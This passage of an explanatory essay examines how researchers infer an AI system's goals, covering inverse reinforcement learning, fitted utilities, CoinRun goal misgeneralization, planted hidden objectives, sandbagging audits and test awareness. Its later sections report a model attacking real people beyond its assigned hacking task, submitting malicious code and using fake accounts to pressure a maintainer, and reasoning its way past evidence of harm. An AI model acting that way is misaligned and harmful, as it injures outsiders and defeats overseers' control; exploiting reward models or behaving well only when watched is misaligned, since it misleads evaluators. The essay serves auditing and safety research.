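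Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be much longer than these. It would have to separate desires from biases, such as *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. It would also have to specify how strong each bias is, and why anchoring seems to have a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is weaker, since an agent's true desires and ways of reasoning might be the shortest way to generate its behaviour. The true account would then be among the simplest. But an account that reverses the sign of every desire and has the planner minimise the score would be almost the same length, so we could not use simplicity to tell what the agent wants from the opposite.

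### Assumptions about rationality

The usual reply is to assume that agents are at least somewhat rational. An agent that wanted B and could easily have it would then sometimes pick B, which rules out the second account in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people must rely on such assumptions when judging each other's desires. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

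Dennett builds rationality into the intentional stance, so for him an agent that always acts against its own desires needs a special explanation. His treatment of the lectern also helps with the third account. If the agent only ever faces one choice, "it wants A" predicts nothing beyond "it always picks A", so there is little reason to attribute a goal. If it also finds A in new places and gets around new obstacles to reach it, attributing the goal starts to help predict its behaviour. The account on which an agent wants to do whatever its policy outputs doesn't help with prediction, because nobody can specify that desire without already knowing the policy.

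How much extra information observers need is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences teach an algorithm to separate the two, and it could then learn much more from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, the two are so entangled that the algorithm sorts the examples correctly but makes large mistakes elsewhere. A more intelligent algorithm would not help, because the categories are not well separated.

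Assuming that a network is rational is riskier than assuming that a person in a familiar situation is. A network that makes consistent mistakes on unusual inputs may appear to be pursuing the result of those mistakes. A chess program that keeps losing a certain type of endgame probably plays those endgames badly, but its record in them would also fit a goal of losing them.

### Evidence from inside the agent

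Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how an agent's internals could reveal its goal. Alice holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the players will compare hands. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will.

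The paper gives an algorithm for each possibility. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the algorithm would know what she wanted, provided the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really measured that. A trained network has no such labels, so a researcher must first establish what each quantity represents.

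Finding a score inside a network does not by itself show whether the network wants high scores or low ones. Suppose a network gives A a score of −1 and B a score of 0, then picks A because its score is lower. The network might want B and choose badly, or the score might equally measure how bad each option is, in which case the network wants A and chooses well. Both readings fit the same arithmetic. The first would gain support if the parts of the network that plan several steps ahead worked towards high scores and only the last step favoured low ones.

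Changing the circumstances can also help identify a goal. If Alice could see Bob's cards, she would call with the better hand if she wanted money and with the worse hand if she wanted him to win. This test still assumes that she acts sensibly on what she sees.

### Final goals, means and habits

An agent that clearly pursues A may do so as a final goal, as a means or out of habit. A *final goal* is something the agent pursues for its own sake. Dennett notes that a basic desire such as comfort usually ends a series of "why?" questions, because nobody needs a further reason for wanting it. A *means* is something the agent pursues because it expects a further result, as the chess player in Chalmers's log aims to move the queen in order to win. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what the response achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann's rule-following planner is an extreme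 case, since changing the rewards does not change what it does.

Take a robot that always fetches a key, unlocks a cupboard and removes a parcel. Watching this routine does not show why it fetches the key, but changing the situation can:

| Change | Key is a final goal | Key is a means to the parcel | Fetching the key is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cupboard visibly open | Fetches the key | Goes straight to the parcel | Fetches the key |
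| Move the key somewhere unfamiliar | Looks for the key | Looks for the key | Goes to the usual place |
| Replace the lock with a keypad and give the robot the code | Fetches the key | Uses the code | Fetches the key |

No single change separates all three. Opening the cupboard identifies a means, and moving the key distinguishes a habit from the other two.

The results can still mislead. A robot that has not noticed the open cupboard will fetch the key even if it wants only the parcel, so researchers have to check whether it believes the cupboard is locked. If the key also opens nine other cupboards, the robot may keep fetching it after one cupboard is open, which makes the key look like a final goal when it is only a means. Money and power have so many uses that an experimenter could rarely remove every reason for wanting them. A robot trained in many buildings might also have a separate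 habit for each layout and appear to search intelligently until someone puts it in a building unlike any of them.

Changing a network's internal values can test the same distinctions more directly. Suppose a researcher finds activations that seem to represent the key as the robot's target, and replaces them with activations from a run where the robot was fetching a lamp. If these activations represent a goal, the robot should head for the lamp, go round obstacles to reach it, and stop searching once it has the lamp. If only the robot's next turn changes, the activations probably represented a movement.

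The researcher could then suppress the state that represents the parcel as a target. If the state for the key also disappears, the robot was probably seeking the key as a means to the parcel. If the state for the key remains, the key may be a final goal or a means to something else.

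## Evidence offered for claims about a model's goals

Experiments on real networks rarely give results as clear as those imagined for the robot and its key. Researchers have still drawn conclusions about models' goals from what the models write, choose and do, and from changes made inside them. One approach applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models.

### Rewards fitted to behaviour

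Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to work backwards from the trained model to the scores. They trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then fitted a new reward function *R̂* that should score non-toxic text above toxic text. If *x* is the non-toxic text's lead, the fitting procedure minimises

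*L*(*x*) = −*x* if *x* > 0, and −2*x* if *x* < 0

so a lead for the toxic text costs twice as much as an equal lead for the non-toxic text gains.

On 500 test sentences, the fitted rewards separated toxic from non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This was slightly better than the original classifier, but *R̂* is meant to reconstruct the reward that shaped the model, and it fails to do so wherever it is right and the classifier is wrong. The main experiment also seems to have fitted *R̂* to sentences from a public collection already labelled toxic or non-toxic, treating them as examples of perfect behaviour. The accuracy may therefore reflect the labels more than the model.

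The fitting procedure produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight performed similarly well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits them, but it doesn't help determine which version, if any, describes the model.

Some of the ambiguity follows from a formula that Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use. Suppose training maximises a reward *R*, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The best possible result gives each reply the probability

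*P*(after) = *P*(before) × exp(*R*/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. If a model gave a polite reply 20% of the time and a rude one 80% of the time, and training changed this to 60% and 40%, then

*R*(polite) − *R*(rude) = β × ln 6 ≈ 1.79β

With β = 1, rewards of 1.79 and 0 fit the behaviour, and so do rewards of 101.79 and 100. With β = 2, rewards of 3.58 and 0 fit it too. The behaviour therefore isn't enough to determine how strong the preference is, or whether replies to one prompt score higher than replies to another.

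The formula also yields a reward for any change in behaviour that only alters how likely the possible replies are. It would yield one even for a model that had only learned to copy polite examples. Finding a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that the model represents or pursues one, and inferring either from the fit is a map-territory error.

Beigi and colleagues accept that they may not recover the reward used in training, and aim only to explain how training changed the model's behaviour. Their reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. Models trained on the reconstructed rewards won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the originals. These are good results for a behavioural clone. The researchers also split the reward into more readable features and used them to detect answers that exploited faults in the reward model, with over 90% precision.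 This method is useful whether or not the model has a goal, but it needs some known examples of each fault.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. The distribution starts broad, and they narrow it over five rounds of comparisons between a model's outputs before and after training. To test the results, they trained new models on the average reward from each round. The first round's reward produced broken text such as "Edit.And....", which avoided toxic words but made little sense. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. A new model trained to maximise a reward inferred from past outputs can therefore produce very different outputs.

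The distribution covers only rewards that add up a fixed set of text features, and more data will usually narrow it even if no reward of that kind describes the model. *Learning from Failures* (2025) proposes focusing on pairs of outputs that a model ranks wrongly or with little confidence, since these carry more information than easy pairs. This helps to choose among the rewards the distribution covers, but it can't show that the right one is among them.

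### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), presented language models with pairs of outcomes and tested whether a consistent utility function could account for the choices. Their model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that

*P*(A chosen over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

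where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has an average utility of 1, B has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

A good fit is informative because it compresses the choices. 
With 500 outcomes, a model could face 124,750 possible pairs, but the utility function uses only 1,000 numbers. A function that fit well would be a real pattern by Dennett's standard and would predict the model's answers to pairs that nobody had tried. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more coherent choices, and concluded that value systems emerge in them.

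Coherent choices don't settle the original question of whether models merely repeat opinions or have values that shape their decisions. A model that imitated one consistent author would also make coherent choices. A model can also choose an outcome when asked, yet do nothing to bring it about when it has the chance.

Critics doubt that the choices are stable enough to count as preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed with the format of the questions. A forced choice can hide this instability. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it picks each outcome half the time when averaged over both orders, so the utility function assigns the two outcomes equal utility. The result would be the same for a model that had weighed the outcomes and found them equal. Before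 attributing a utility function to the model rather than just to the questionnaire, researchers need to vary the wording, allow the model to refuse to choose, and compare its answers with what it does.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The agents learned to reach the end skilfully, but their success was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

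When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated this, then found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level.

The experiment is strong evidence that the first agent was not simply seeking coins. It also shows that knowing the training reward would not have been enough to identify the agent's goal. Training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so anyone who used the reward function to predict its behaviour in the new levels would have been wrong.

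Running past the coin is weaker evidence that the agent wanted to reach the end of the level. An agent with a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would have done the same. Testing the agent on levels that end on the left, or that require a long detour back, could distinguish these explanations. "The end of the level" is the designers' description, and attributing it to the network confuses that description with what the network learned, unless the agent also heads for the end when it is somewhere else.

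The agent may not have ignored the coin completely, either. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than their baseline did. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent did 3.63% better than expected, but describes it as plausible that the agent had only become better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer will run into more coins whatever its goal. The paper also describes an agent that went on learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, and this agent did go for the coin. The rewards from the original levels were therefore compatible with either result, and the difference came from the learning method and the extra experience.

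### Changing a target from inside

The same team had trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini and colleagues looked inside one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right.

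The researchers identified eleven channels, each a grid of activations covering the maze, that track where the cheese is. By changing activations in these channels, they could partly redirect the mouse towards places with no cheese. This is much better evidence than watching the mouse, because they changed a specific internal state and the behaviour changed in the predicted direction. Their control was incomplete, which fits their finding that the network has several context-dependent goals and stores the cheese's location in more than one place.

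It is less clear what the channels represent. They may hold a target, the place the mouse is trying to reach, or a belief about where the cheese is, which other parts of the network use to decide where to go. Altering either would send a cheese-seeking mouse to the new place. If someone trained the network further to avoid cheese, a belief could stay the same while the mouse began to run away from that place, but a target would have to change. Calling the channels "goal channels" after the first experiment would assume that they hold a target, which nobody had tested.

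In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found internal plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained linear probes to predict from the network's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. When they altered those activations, the network often followed the altered plan, so it was using the information the probes detected. The experiment supports the claim that the network plans, but it doesn't establish which goal the plans serve. The same pushes could serve a goal of solving the puzzle or a goal of covering as many marked squares as possible, and these goals would lead to different behaviour mainly in puzzles that have no solution.

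### Goals that researchers planted

None of these experiments can be checked against a known answer, because nobody chose the goal that the network learned. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by deliberately giving a language model a goal. They first trained it on documents about supposed faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these faults. The model also exploited faults that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

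Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit the objective from the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The result shows that these methods can find at least one hidden objective, and that access made a large difference. It is less clear how well they would find a goal that arose by accident. The planted goal came from documents that described it in words, so a search of the training data could find it, but the CoinRun agent's data contains no statement that reaching the end is good. Someone could also find the planted objective by recognising a familiar idea in the features, whereas an accidental goal may not match any idea people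 have a name for. Training can also pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, as the lists of numbers did with the preference for owls.

Tools that find planted goals might also find accidental ones. An autoencoder is fitted to a network's activations regardless of how they arose, and if an accidental goal guides behaviour in many situations, some internal state probably carries it. Even if the tools can't find accidental goals, testing them on planted ones lets researchers discard methods that fail under favourable conditions.

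Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar assessment as a personal view. Investigators can usually find hidden goals that developers have planted, provided the model is aware of them, but Taylor thinks today's research may be in "easy-mode". In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones, so planted traits are not always easy to find.

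Researchers also need to test an auditing method on models with no planted goal, because its success rate on planted goals does not measure how often it reports a hidden goal that isn't there. Suppose that 10 models in 100 have a hidden goal, and that a method detects nine of them but also reports a hidden goal in a fifth of the other 90. It will then produce 18 false reports and nine correct ones, so two thirds of its reports will be wrong.

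### Replaying an incident

A real incident has the opposite advantage, since nobody designed the conduct to be found. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but could also reach the open internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

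Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". One explanation is therefore that it mistook them for part of the exercise, in which case its goal might have been harmless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing what the model knew. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers:

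1. took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code;
2. replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones;
3. added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise;
4. let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet;
5. separately asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

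If the mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking was harmful and out of scope. But with 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 runs. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence against the simple explanation. They are also evidence against the idea that the model was determined to attack whatever happened, since an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 runs. An instruction affected its behaviour much more than facts about harm did.

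Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted against their own statements. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap, so anyone relying on a single question might have reached a different conclusion about the other three.

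Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although that was the correct year. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

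A model that strongly expected everything in a hacking exercise to be staged would also produce one-sided arguments. The better evidence for motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although it had found nothing to support this. Even so, the model may sometimes have known about the harm without considering it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A direct question makes a model consider something it might otherwise never have taken into account when choosing its next step. Researchers could ask the model the question in the middle of the task and see whether its later actions changed, which would help separate failing to consider harm from disregarding it.

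The replay also starts with an attack already under way, and a model may tend to continue whatever its summary describes. To see how general the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 other simulated exercises that began with a record of failed attempts. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model stopped before doing so, they classified the main reason given in its written reasoning.

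| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
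| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, possibly for different reasons. If their stated reasons are accurate, making the attack easier should change GPT-5.5's behaviour more than Opus 5.5's. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

The pattern is consistent with an attack used as a means of completing the assigned task. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wanted to harm the maintainer for its own sake. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finished tasks and so favoured reasoning that reached convenient conclusions. They call their evidence for this indirect because they had little information about the training. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect the internal process. The experiments showed that the model's statements about the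 maintainer did not control its actions, so inferring a belief directly from the word "persona" would confuse its words with its beliefs.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that doesn't. If it thinks the internet is simulated, it may attack because it expects no harm, and the test will overestimate the danger. It may instead hold back because it thinks someone is testing its conduct, and the test will then underestimate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to apply to real exercises. The attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

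Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often and suspected a test much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of testing explains the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

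Good behaviour in tests can be much weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model often suspected it was being tested. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and the model never suspected a test, its true rate of attempts would very probably be below 1%, since a higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. But suppose it suspected a test in 270 of the runs and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 30 runs would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they would be compatible with a rate of nearly 10%. Those 30 might also be unusual scenarios, and the model might have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

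Discarding every run in which a model mentions a simulation would exclude some valid evidence about its goals. Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated, and OpenAI found statements of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary use. A model's stated suspicion may also just rationalise something it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as unreal.

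Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a model whose goal is to behave well and one whose goal is to pass the test will act alike while both expect to be watched. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. Researchers with access to the weights could suppress the activations associated with suspicion of being tested and see whether the conduct changes. They would first have to show that those activations represent suspicion rather than, say, caution about harm, since suppressing caution would make even a model with good goals behave worse.
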